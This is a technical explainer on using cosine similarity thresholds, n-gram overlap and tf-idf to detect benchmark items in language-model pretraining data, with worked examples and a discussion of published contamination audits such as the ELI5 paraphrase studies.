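# Cosine-similarity thresholds for finding benchmark items in pretraining data

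## What the check looks for and how it works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score language models. The score should estimate how well a model does on new questions of the same kind. It becomes unreliable if the model's training data contained the questions or text that gives them away, a problem called contamination. One common way to look for contamination is to turn each question and each stretch of training text into a vector (a list of numbers). The researcher then computes the cosine similarity between question and text vectors, which measures how nearly they point the same way, and flags pairs that score at or above a chosen threshold.

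An evaluation item is a single question or task, including its answer if the answer is part of the text being compared. A passage is the stretch of training text the item is compared with, often a slice of a longer document.

Contamination matters because a model can reproduce an answer from its training text without being able to work it out. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly, and 30 of the items were in its training data with their answers. If it got those 30 from memory, it answered 50 of the 70 unseen items correctly, and its score on new questions is nearer 71% than 80%. Real effects are seldom so clean and vary widely between benchmarks, but you can't tell from the score alone which correct answers were memorized.

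### The pretraining corpus

Language models get most of their training text in pretraining, the first stage, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The text used in this stage, called the pretraining corpus, is mostly web pages, with books, scientific articles and code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest training sets contain tens of trillions of words and are growing 3.7 times a year. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models, released in 2026, on more than 32 trillion tokens.

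There is too much text for people to read, so the search has to be automatic. It also requires the training text, which outsiders rarely have, so only the developer can run the check on most leading models. DeepSeek's paper on V4, for example, names no specific datasets, as The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out. Outsiders can check models with published training data, such as Olmo 3, and much of the best evidence comes from these models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for benchmark items. They used only 1% of the pretraining text and all of the much smaller datasets from the later training stages, but still had about 350 million texts to compare with each item.

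### The ladder of overlap

Training text can resemble a benchmark item more or less closely. For example, the test half of MATH, a set of competition problems, includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a paraphrase of it in MATH's own training half. Examples of other degrees of resemblance are easy to construct from the same question.

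| Rung | What the training passage contains |
|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11? |
| Near-duplicate | 14) How many 3-digit positive integers are multiples of 11? |
| Paraphrase | How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11? |
| Translation | Combien d'entiers positifs à trois chiffres sont des multiples de 11 ? |
| Same problem, other numbers | How many four-digit positive integers are multiples of 7? |
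| Same topic only | What is the smallest prime factor of 143? |

Copies of test items have also been found for benchmarks other than MATH. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's later-stage datasets (the Olmo team has since fixed this). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that 132 of the Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, were in the training data in a different format. Translated benchmarks are also easy to make. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI machine-translated all of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to test the model in other languages, so that "Why is the sky blue?" became "Kāpēc debesis ir zilas?" in Latvian. Any such file that reaches the web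 can end up in a training corpus.

Yang and colleagues give an example of changed numbers from GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In the test item, Emil is 19, and when he is 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training item, Diane is 16, and when she is 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both items ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages.

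Researchers disagree about how closely pretraining text must match a test item to count as contamination, and even about whether a verbatim copy of the question is enough. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as a leak of information that signals the correct answer to at least one test example. A verbatim copy of the question without its answer generally falls outside that definition, though they expect it to help the model and note that other researchers count it. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, count any leak of evaluation data, but distinguish leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question and answer together. A check that compares only the question text cannot tell these two kinds of leak apart.

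At lower similarity scores, researchers disagree about which matches in meaning count as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues count paraphrases. Yang and colleagues count paraphrases and translations, but leave it as an "open question" whether a problem with changed numbers counts. Spiesberger and colleagues judge by function instead of wording. They call a training problem a semantic duplicate of a benchmark item if learning to solve the problem is enough to solve the item. This category is broader than paraphrase because it includes training problems that contain the item as a part. For example, a problem asking for both the number and the sum of the three-digit multiples of 11 would be a semantic duplicate of an item asking for only one of them. An easier problem that covers only part of the item would not qualify.

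The share of benchmark items counted as contaminated can range from almost none to almost all depending on the similarity threshold, so a contamination figure reported without its threshold is nearly meaningless.

### Vectors and cosine similarity

Suppose the whole vocabulary consists of two words, "egg" and "dollar". An item that uses "egg" three times and "dollar" four times becomes the vector (3, 4). A passage that uses "egg" four times and "dollar" three times becomes (4, 3). Each vector is an arrow on a sheet of graph paper, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

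cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line is the dot product, the product of the two "egg" counts plus the product of the two "dollar" counts, or 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The bottom line is the product of the arrows' lengths. The item's arrow has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 by Pythagoras, and the passage's arrow also has length 5. The similarity is therefore 24 / 25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

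A second passage uses "dollar" twice and never mentions eggs, so its vector is (0, 2). The dot product is 8 and the lengths are 5 and 2, so the similarity is 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. Two texts with no word in common would score 0. A passage with the vector (6, 8) would score 1 against the item, because dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction.

Real vectors are longer. Some are word-count vectors, with one number for each of many thousands of words. Others are embeddings, fixed-size vectors computed by a neural network that was trained to give related texts vectors pointing in similar directions. The formula is the same for both, but embeddings can contain negative numbers, so their cosine can in principle be as low as −1. The cosine depends only on the information in the vectors, so if they don't record word order, two texts that differ only in word order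 will score 1.

### The check in five steps

1. Turn every evaluation item and every passage into a vector, using the same method for both.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each item with every passage.
3. For each item, keep the highest score.
4. Flag the item if that score reaches the threshold.
5. Report the share of items flagged.

Each item q gets the score s(q) = max cos(q, p), where the maximum is taken over all passages p. For a threshold t, the reported figure is the fraction of the N items with s(q) ≥ t.

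The same benchmark and corpus can yield different contamination figures depending on the threshold. If a benchmark has four items with highest scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.55, a threshold of 0.90 flags two of them, or 50%. A threshold of 0.80 flags 75%, and one of 0.95 flags 25%. Published work uses fixed cut-offs like these. Ravaut and colleagues describe how the team that built Open-Platypus, a fine-tuning dataset, counted a test question as contaminated if its similarity to any training item exceeded 0.80.

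The first step requires choosing which part of the item to turn into a vector. Spiesberger and colleagues separated the questions of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, from their solutions when they searched pretraining text, but joined the two when they searched question-and-answer data. The second step takes the most computation. MBPP's cleaned-up test set has only 257 tasks, but checking them against 350 million texts takes about 90 billion comparisons.

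Because the check keeps each item's highest score, one close passage is enough to flag an item. This is reasonable if the researcher is worried about a single exposure. But the final figure is the share of items flagged, so an item with one match counts the same as an item with a thousand. Some of the matches may not be real, so careful researchers have a person or a language model read the closest pairs before reporting any results.

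### N-gram overlap, the usual alternative

Most developers use a simpler method and look for shared strings. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram overlap flags an item if one of its n-grams also occurs in the training text. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used runs of 13 words, lowercased and stripped of punctuation. An item shorter than 13 words had to match in full. When they filtered the training data, they ignored any 13-gram that appeared in more than ten documents, since most of those were stock phrases and legal boilerplate. According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character strings from each item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of them occurred in the training data.

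Other developers have used runs of 8 or 10, and some measure how much of an item matches instead of checking whether any of it does. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search index for very large corpora, takes every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word in the item. It rates the item clean if fewer than 20% of these strings occur in the corpus, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious if the share is in between.

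The method is fast, its matches are easy to inspect, and it is still in use. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes 13-gram matching across a corpus of about 805 billion tokens. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses the same length to remove test items before rescoring, which removed 161 of 36,934 items for one corpus.

The 13-word rule misses reworded items because it needs an unbroken run of matching words. A sentence of 25 words contains thirteen runs of 13 words, and the middle word is in all of them, so replacing that one word leaves no run intact. Ordinary paraphrase changes far more than one word. Yang and colleagues give a GSM-8K item that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and a reworded version that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The two tell the same story with the same numbers, but the longest run of words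 they share is four ("muffins for her friends"). Short items are even easier to miss. The MATH question about multiples of 11 has nine words, so all of it must match, and writing "3-digit" for "three-digit" is enough to hide it.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on three MMLU subjects, a 10-gram rule caught none of the reworded items. This is limited evidence of what the rule misses, because their procedure checks each rewording with a detector such as n-gram overlap and tries again if the detector catches it. Spiesberger and colleagues offer better evidence, since they studied semantic duplicates that were already in Olmo 3's data. GPT-3's 13-gram rule would have removed 6.09% of the pairs they confirmed for CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and 0.10% of those for MBPP. GPT-4's 50-character rule would have removed 6.52% and 0.27%. The Olmo team had already decontaminated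 its data, which had presumably removed some of the easy matches. The figures therefore describe what string matching misses in a corpus that has already been filtered, which is the kind most people have when they run a second check.

### Misses and false alarms

Any such check can miss a true duplicate or raise a false alarm by flagging a pair that is not a duplicate. Misses lower recall, the share of true duplicates that the check flags. False alarms lower precision, the share of flagged pairs that are true duplicates.

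Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recognise semantic duplicates of CodeForces problems and tested it on 512 pairs, 128 of them duplicates. It flagged 110 pairs, of which 107 were duplicates, so its precision was 97% (107/110) and its recall was 84% (107/128).

N-gram overlap also raises false alarms, though it is better known for its misses. Brown and colleagues found that their rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. In every overlap they inspected, the training data contained the source text quoted in the item but not the question and its answer. Multiple-choice items can also match on their options alone. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that match because both end in the same list of "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

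Raising the threshold of a cosine check reduces false alarms but misses more duplicates. Precision also depends on how common duplicates are. They made up a quarter of the pairs in the CodeForces trial, but Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that only about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. At that rate, a check that wrongly flagged just 1% of non-duplicates would raise about 100 false alarms for every four duplicates, and its precision would be under 4%. The real false-alarm rate should be lower, because most passages in a corpus are easier to reject than the pairs in a trial like that one, but it has to be very low before most flags are right.

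Precision is easy to estimate by reading a sample of the flagged pairs. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many duplicates the check missed, and nobody knows that number for a corpus of trillions of words.

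## Comparing word counts, and why rewording defeats the comparison

Word-count vectors are the simplest to build. They need no neural network, and the words two texts share explain why the pair scored highly. But the vectors record only which words a text uses, so an item and its paraphrase can score lower than two items with different answers.

### Building the vector

Software usually lowercases the text, strips the punctuation, splits the rest into words and counts each one. For a single question, almost every number in the vector is zero. The MATH test item about multiples of 11 and its paraphrase in MATH's training half make a good worked example:

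- Test item: How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?
- Training item: How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?

Each question has nine words and repeats none of them, so each vector contains nine ones and has length √9 = 3. The questions share five words ("how", "many", "positive", "are" and "11"), so the dot product is 5 and the cosine similarity is 5 / (3 × 3) = 0.56. When neither text repeats a word, the cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts.

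Replacing 11 with 7 in the test item produces a question that shares eight of its nine words with the original and scores 8/9 = 0.89, but its answer is 128 and the original's is 81. Any threshold low enough to flag the paraphrase also flags this question. Anyone who counts changed numbers as contamination would want both flagged, but a threshold of 0.56 also flags many different problems, such as "How many positive integers are factors of 11?", which has the answer two and scores 0.82 against the test item.

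Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found that 79 problems in the MATH test set (1.58%) reword training problems in this way.

### What the settings change

Word-count vectors depend on several choices about what to count. The table gives the similarity of three questions to the test item under some common choices.

| Vector built from | Paraphrase ("divisible by 11") | Same question about 7 | "Factors of 11" |
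|---|---|---|---|
| All single words | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Single words, no stop words | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Single words, hyphens split, "three" written as "3" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Word pairs | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Word triples | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Single words with tf-idf weights (invented frequencies) | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The paraphrase comes last in every row.

Stop words are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that many systems delete before counting. Without "how", "many", "are", "of" and "by", the test item and its paraphrase have five words each and share only "positive" and "11", so the score falls to 2/5 = 0.40. In longer texts, stop words can supply much of the score. The GSM-8K item about Janet's ducks and its rewording have a similarity of 0.71, and three words ("the", "for" and "she") supply 27 of the 64 points in the dot product. Even with stop words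 counted, the rewording scores lower than a copy of the original in which the ducks lay 20 eggs instead of 16, which scores 0.99 although the answer changes from $18 to $26.

Stemming cuts words to a common root, so that "bakes" in the original story about Janet matches "bake" in the rewording. It doesn't help with the MATH pair, because "multiples" and "divisible" share no root. It can also merge words that have little to do with each other. For example, the widely used Porter stemmer turns both "positive" and "position" into "posit".

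Splitting the text differently helps more. If the software breaks words at hyphens and writes "three" as "3", the paraphrase's score rises to 0.70. With stop words removed as well, it scores 0.67 and overtakes the question about factors, which drops to 0.61. It still scores below the question about 7 (0.83), which differs from the test item in one word, while the paraphrase still has "numbers" for "integers" and "divisible" for "multiples". The way text is split can also hide differences between questions. The default settings of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, drop one-character words, so the question about multiples of 7 and the same question about multiples of 9 get identical vectors and a score of 1.

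Counting word pairs (bigrams) or triples (trigrams) instead of single words captures some of the word order. "Does 7 divide 14?" and "Does 14 divide 7?" score 1 on single words and 0 on pairs. But replacing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks two pairs or three triples. The MATH paraphrase keeps only one of eight pairs, "how many", and no triples.

### Weighting by tf-idf

Raw counts treat "are" and "multiples" as equally informative. Tf-idf corrects this by multiplying a word's count by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer. The British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones proposed the rarity factor in 1972, and the most common version of the weight is

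w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / nₜ)

where tf(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in text d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and nₜ is the number of those texts that contain t. A word that occurs in every text gets log 1 = 0 and drops out, so tf-idf does much of the work of a stop list. The cosine formula stays the same, with weights in place of counts.

Suppose the collection has a million passages. The five stop words occur in all of them, "11" and "7" in 100,000 each, "positive", "numbers" and "factors" in 10,000 each, and the remaining words, such as "integers" and "divisible", in 1,000 each. With base-10 logarithms, their respective weights are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The test item's squared weights add up to 32 and the paraphrase's to 27. The shared words "positive" and "11" contribute 4 + 1 = 5 to the dot product, so the similarity is 5 / √(32 × 27) = 0.17. The question about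 7 shares everything with the test item except the number, so its similarity is 31/32 = 0.97.

Tf-idf has made the problem worse. Rewording tends to replace the rare, informative words, which now have most of the weight, while numbers are common on the web and have little. The order would flip only if the squared weight of "11" exceeded the sum of the squared weights of "three-digit", "integers" and "multiples" (assuming their replacements are about equally rare). That might happen in a collection of only arithmetic problems, where "integers" is an everyday word. A tf-idf score therefore also depends on the collection that supplied the frequencies, and a threshold tuned with one collection may not suit another.

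### Similarity and test scores in five datasets

One way to test a similarity score is to check whether models do better on the items that score highly. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, did this with word counts. In each of five datasets, they compared the test items with the training items, which is easier than searching a pretraining corpus because both sides contain the same kind of text. After dropping stop words, they computed the cosine between each test item and every training item and kept the highest score for each test item. They averaged these scores over the test set and reported the average on a scale of 0 to 100.

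| Dataset | Single words | Word pairs | Word triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMed (protein interactions), random split | 96.95 | 82.29 | 73.15 |
| AIMed, split by source document | 67.14 | 36.07 | 20.77 |
| ChEMU (chemical names in patents) | 68.45 | 42.39 | 31.63 |
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 46.06 | 17.38 | 1.39 |
| BC2GM (gene names) | 33.19 | 13.12 | 4.20 |
| BC3ACT (articles on protein interactions) | 26.76 | 6.91 | 1.81 |

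This kind of average doesn't measure the share of items that are contaminated. A test set in which half the items score 100 and half score 0 has the same average as one in which every item scores 50. When the researchers compared only the gene names that BC2GM asks models to find, the average was about 71, but just 2,308 of the 6,331 names in the test set (36%) had an exact match in the training data.

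The two AIMed rows come from the same data. AIMed has no official test set, so researchers usually split it at random. A single document, or even a single sentence, can then supply both training and test items. One such sentence mentions three proteins. The training item is about whether the first and third interact, and the test item is about whether the second and third do. Placeholder words mark the pair in question. The two items contain the same words in a different order, so their similarity is 100. When Elangovan and colleagues put each document entirely in either the training set or the test set, the three models they tested lost 13 to 14 points of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. BioBERT, the best of them, fell from 77.9 to 64.4.

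For the other four datasets, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, and sorted the test items into bands by their best single-word match. A dash marks a band with no or almost no items.

| Dataset and measure | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMU, F1 | – | 85.6 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| BC2GM, F1 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
| BC3ACT, F1 | 56.4 | 59.9 | 63.0 | – |
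| BC3ACT, accuracy | 85.8 | 78.8 | 77.5 | – |
| SST2, accuracy | 85.0 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 96.8 |

Scores mostly rise with similarity, but on BC2GM the top band does worse than the two below it. That band holds only 47 of the 5,000 test items, and many of those are fragments such as "Copyright 1999 Academic Press." The researchers traced the drop to six items whose gene names BERT missed, even though the same sentences appear word for word in its training set.

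On BC3ACT, accuracy falls as F1 rises. Half the training items are positive, but only 910 of the 6,000 test items are, and positive test items have slightly closer matches in training. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains the fall. On SST2, the low accuracy of 85.0 comes from 1.1% of the test items. When they instead split the test set into four equal groups by similarity, accuracy was 92.8, 93.2, 94.1 and 92.9, with no clear trend.

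These comparisons can't prove that overlap caused the higher scores. Items that resemble many others may be routine, and a model could score well on them for that reason. The AIMed result is better evidence because the same data and models gave different scores when only the split changed.

A threshold also means little without a description of the vectors. In the study, 32% of SST2 test items have a best match of 0.50 or more when the vectors count single words, compared with 5% for word pairs and 0.5% for triples.

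Comparing word counts also produces false alarms. In SST2, the training text "good movie" scores 100 against the test text "it's still not a good movie". The stop list removed "not" along with "it's", "still" and "a", which left identical vectors for opposite opinions. With every word counted, the score would be about 53. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can find similarity where the meanings differ, but consider it "arguably adequate" for detecting simple leaks. They also see a chicken-and-egg problem in using a machine-learning model to measure similarity of meaning, since that model has its own weaknesses.

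### The ELI5 split

None of this measures how often real paraphrases get past a word-count check. The closest thing to a natural experiment is ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Its creators used tf-idf to keep duplicates out of the held-out questions, and other researchers later looked for duplicates it had missed.

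For *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected about 272,000 questions with paragraph-length answers. They computed the tf-idf similarity of every pair of questions, about 37 billion in all, and drew the validation and test sets from questions with no close neighbour. That left 237,000 questions for training, 10,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing.

A larger release followed, with posts up to August 2019. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5*, the dataset's makers ranked the question titles by tf-idf similarity to their nearest neighbour and held out those with the lowest values. The held-out sets contain 34,324 of the 306,958 questions, or about 11%. This strict filter holds out the questions whose wording is least like that of any other question, rather than removing pairs above a fixed score.

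Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, audited the version of ELI5 in KILT, a collection of tasks that require knowledge from Wikipedia. KILT's training set has 272,634 questions, the same number as the larger release, but its validation set has only 1,507. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, explain that crowd workers looked for supporting evidence in Wikipedia for 3,000 validation questions and found it for 1,507. The audit therefore covers questions that Wikipedia can help to answer, and these may be more ordinary and more often asked than the rest.

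The audit first used a neural retriever, a model that turns texts into embeddings and finds the nearest ones, to fetch the seven training questions most similar to each validation question. Three crowd workers then rated the pairs for 300 validation questions 0 for no paraphrase relationship, 1 for different questions on similar topics, or 2 for approximately the same question. Krishna and colleagues took the majority rating and checked the annotations by hand.

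They found that 81% of the validation questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had at least one training question on a similar topic. Paraphrases made up 39.5% of all pairs, or nearly three per validation question. They call 81% a minimum, and the count would indeed have missed any paraphrase outside the nearest seven training questions. But the figure also depends on where the raters drew the line between a 1 and a 2, and the raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

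Krishna and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on pairs of questions from Quora. It found a paraphrase for 43.6% of the validation set and 46% of the 300 questions that people had rated. They noticed that it often rejected valid paraphrases whose words or grammar differed a lot, which would explain part of the gap.

When paraphrased questions go undetected, a system can score well by copying training answers. A system that returned the longest answer attached to any of the seven nearest training questions scored 21.1 on the validation set, higher than two systems that looked up Wikipedia passages and wrote their own answers (16.1 and 18.5). The metric, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer and is easy to game, since repeating the question five times scored 20.0. The copying result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the answers, but it shows that a leaderboard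 built on this split could reward recalling training answers.

### A stricter count

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) thought the 81% was far too high. Their dataset, *CREPE*, contains questions from the same forum, many of which rest on a false assumption. To see how many questions had duplicates in the training data, they used the same retriever to fetch seven neighbours for each of 104 validation questions and applied a four-point scale.

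| Rating | Meaning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different meaning and intention | 45.2% |
| 2 | Similar intention, but a different literal meaning or underlying assumption | 31.7% |
| 3 | Paraphrase that takes background knowledge to recognise | 6.7% |
| 4 | Plain paraphrase | 16.3% |

Only 23.1% of the questions scored a 3 or a 4. In a typical pair that scored 2, both questions are about DNA after a blood transfusion, but only one wrongly assumes that the transfused red blood cells carry DNA. That difference matters for CREPE, whose task is to spot such assumptions, but it matters less for contamination, because an answer to one question could still reveal much of the answer to the other.

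The definition of a paraphrase can't account for the whole gap. Adding the 2s brings the figure to only 55%, and samples of 300 and 104 questions are too large for chance to explain the rest. The two audits may have looked at different splits. Yu and colleagues say only that they sampled "the validation set", which could mean ELI5's or CREPE's, and they divided CREPE by posting date without a tf-idf filter. One of their examples suggests they sampled CREPE's. The validation question "What is the difference between centrifugal and centripetal force?" matched the training question "The difference between centrifugal force and centripetal force." With stop words removed, the two have a word-count similarity of 0.94, so ELI5's filter, which held out the least similar 11% of questions, should have kept the first out of the validation set.

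Such a filter would miss another of their examples. "How is information retained in solid-state memory devices after power is turned off?" and "How do electronics keep memory after you take all power sources away?" mean the same thing but share only four words and score 0.30. Since real duplicates appear at both 0.30 and 0.94, it is unsurprising that Yu and colleagues struggled to find a suitable threshold when they tried to filter paraphrases automatically. They tried tf-idf and BLEU, a measure of n-gram overlap from machine translation, then gave up and kept all the questions.

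A third paper, *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues, 2021), compared ELI5's questions using embeddings. It also found substantial overlap between the training and held-out sets, though much less than 81%.

The true figure is therefore uncertain, and 81% probably reflects a generous definition applied to a particular subset. Many paraphrases still clearly survived a strict tf-idf filter, since even the Quora classifier, which tends to miss heavily reworded pairs, found one for more than four in ten validation questions. Nobody has measured the filter's recall. The audits counted the held-out questions that still had a paraphrase in training, not the duplicates the filter had already kept out. The rate also does not carry over to other benchmarks, because people on a question forum ask the same things year after year, whereas an exam question written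 for a benchmark may have no paraphrase anywhere.

Later datasets built from the forum have relied less on word similarity. CREPE put questions from 2018 and earlier in its training set and questions from 2019 in its validation and test sets. ELI5-Category takes its training and validation questions from different topics. Krishna and colleagues had recommended either holding out whole topics or retrieving likely paraphrases automatically and having people check them. Someone comparing an existing benchmark with an existing corpus can use only the second method, which needs a retriever that can find paraphrases even when the words have changed.

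## What dividing by length does and does not do

The cosine formula divides the dot product of two vectors by both of their lengths, whatever the vectors count. This step, called length normalisation, cancels the effect of repeating a text. It also lowers the score of an item copied into a long page, and the score does not show how many words a match is based on.

### Why a text pasted twice scores 1

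Multiply every count in a vector a by the same positive number c. Each product in the dot product grows by a factor of c, so their sum does too. Each squared count grows by c², so the vector's length (the square root of the sum of the squares) grows by c. The two factors cancel:

cos(ca, b) = (ca · b) / (‖ca‖ × ‖b‖) = c(a · b) / (c‖a‖ × ‖b‖) = cos(a, b)

Repeating a text doubles every word count, so its vector a becomes 2a, and cos(2a, a) = 1. The same is true for any number of copies. If the vector counts word pairs instead, the cosine is only approximately 1, because a new pair appears where the copies meet. In the nine-word MATH question about multiples of 11, the new pair is "11 how", and the cosine between the question and its doubled version is 0.98.

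Search engines needed this property long before anyone checked benchmarks. *Pivoted Document Length Normalization* (Singhal, Buckley and Mitra, 1996) gives two reasons why long documents would otherwise have an advantage. They repeat words, which makes their counts larger, and they use more distinct words, which lets them match more queries. For example, the query "egg dollar" has the vector (1, 1), and its dot product with a page whose vector is (4, 3) is 7. If the page's text is pasted ten times, the dot product rises to 70, although the page is no more useful to the reader. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors gives both versions a score of 0.99.

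Dividing by vector length removes all information about the length of the original document, as the Stanford NLP Group's *Pivoted normalized document length* points out. Whether this helps depends on why the document is long. HathiTrust, a digital library, quotes the search researcher Stephen Robertson on two extreme cases. A long document may cover the same material as a short one in more words, or it may cover more material, like several unrelated short documents joined together. Robertson argued that a search engine should correct for length in the first case but not in the second. Cosine similarity corrects for it in both, so it treats a web page with fifty exam questions, which is close to the second extreme, the same way as a text pasted twice, which is the clearest example of the first.

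Singhal and colleagues measured how document length affects cosine-based retrieval. They used 741,856 documents from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations, along with 50 queries and 9,805 pairs of a query and a document known to be relevant to it. They sorted the documents by length into groups of 1,000 and compared each group's share of the relevant documents with its share of the retrieved documents. Cosine-based retrieval returned short documents more often than their relevance justified and longer ones less often, in all six parts of the collection.

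The exception was documents of more than 20,000 bytes, over six times the average, which the system retrieved slightly too often. Singhal and colleagues explain that a document's chance of matching a query word grows in proportion to the number of different words it contains, while the length of its vector grows more slowly, roughly as that number to the power 0.6. In a very long document, dividing by the vector's length therefore no longer makes up for the extra matches.

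### Items copied into long passages

Suppose an item has m different words, each used once, and someone copies it whole into a passage of M different words, also each used once. The texts share m words, so the dot product is m. The vectors have lengths √m and √M, which gives

cos = m / (√m × √M) = √(m/M)

A 20-word item scores only √(20/500) = 0.20 against a 500-word passage that contains it verbatim. To reach a threshold t, the item must make up at least a fraction t² of the passage's words.

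| Threshold | Share of the passage the item must fill | Longest passage for a 20-word item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 80 words |
| 0.80 | 64% | 31 words |
| 0.90 | 81% | 24 words |
| 0.95 | 90% | 22 words |

If a document consists of two questions of equal length with no words in common, each scores only √(1/2) = 0.71 against the document, so a threshold of 0.80 misses both. With twenty such questions, each would score 0.22. Pages that list several questions in a row are common on the web. The documentation for *Decon*, a contamination checker from Ai2, the developer of Olmo 3, shows a training document with a physics question about a silvered lens between two other questions.

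Plagiarism-detection researchers had the same problem in the 1990s. In *SCAM* (1995), Shivakumar and Garcia-Molina wanted to detect full and partial copies of registered documents. If a registered document consists of three words and a new document contains those three and five others, the cosine is √(3/8) ≈ 0.61, but a copy-detection system should report complete overlap.

Real passages repeat words, which changes the score. Suppose the 500-word passage uses "the" 30 times and its other 470 words once each, and the item uses "the" once. The score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, but an unrelated item that shares only "the" would score 0.18. Deleting stop words removes most of this effect and brings the score back towards the value the formula gives.

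Even then, the formula's scores are a little too high. The average TREC document in Singhal and colleagues' study had about 108 different terms. If none had repeated, the vector's length would have been about 10.4, but the average length was 13.36, despite a weighting that damped repeated words. A 20-word item copied into a passage with that average vector length would score about 0.33 instead of the predicted 0.43, provided its words appear nowhere else in the passage. Passage length affects embeddings too, but not according to this formula.

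### Replaced words and added words

Now suppose the passage is the same length as the item, but someone has replaced k of the item's n words with words that were not in it. The texts share n − k words and both vectors have length √n, so

cos = (n − k) / n

A threshold of 0.80 therefore allows up to a fifth of the words to change. A 50-word item can lose ten words and still be flagged, and a five-word item can lose one. A four-word item can't lose any, because 3/4 is below the threshold.

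Adding words lowers the score much less than replacing words does. If someone keeps all n words and adds j new ones, the burial formula gives a score of √(n/(n + j)). A 20-word item scores 0.82 with ten words added, but 0.75 with only five replaced. The check is therefore fairly good at finding an item with an added introductory sentence, but poor at finding one rewritten throughout.

Removing length normalisation would not fix the cases where a different question outscores a paraphrase. "What is the capital of Australia?" scores 0.83 against "What is the capital of Austria?" and 0.77 against "Which city is the capital of Australia?" It shares five words with each, so both dot products are 5, and no threshold on the dot product could separate them. The MATH question and its paraphrase are equally long but still score only 0.56, because they use different words and normalisation corrects only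 for length.

### How much evidence a score rests on

Two five-word texts that share four words score 0.80, and so do two 50-word texts that share 40, but the shorter match is far more likely to be a coincidence.

To estimate how much more likely this is, suppose each word of the item makes up 1 in 500 words of the corpus, and the words of a passage are independent of one another. There are five ways to choose which four of the item's five words appear in a five-word passage, and 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways to place them. Each of these 600 arrangements has a probability of (1/500)⁴, so the total is 600 / 62.5 billion, or about 1 in 100 million. The same calculation for other lengths gives the following figures at a threshold of 0.80.

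| Words in the item and the passage | Words they must share | Chance that an unrelated passage is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 8 | 1 in 50 trillion |
| 20 | 16 | 1 in 3 × 10²² |
| 50 | 40 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

In a billion passages, the five-word item would have about ten accidental matches, and the others would almost certainly have none. Short questions also tend to use common words. If each word made up 1 in 100 words of the corpus, the five-word item would have about 6,000 accidental matches.

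The rates for real text are higher than for random text at every length, because pages on the same topic share vocabulary, and forms and templates repeat whole sentences. When two 50-word texts share 40 words, they probably have a common source or template, which may or may not reveal the item. But very short texts can score high by chance alone, and the "good movie" match in SST2 rested on two words.

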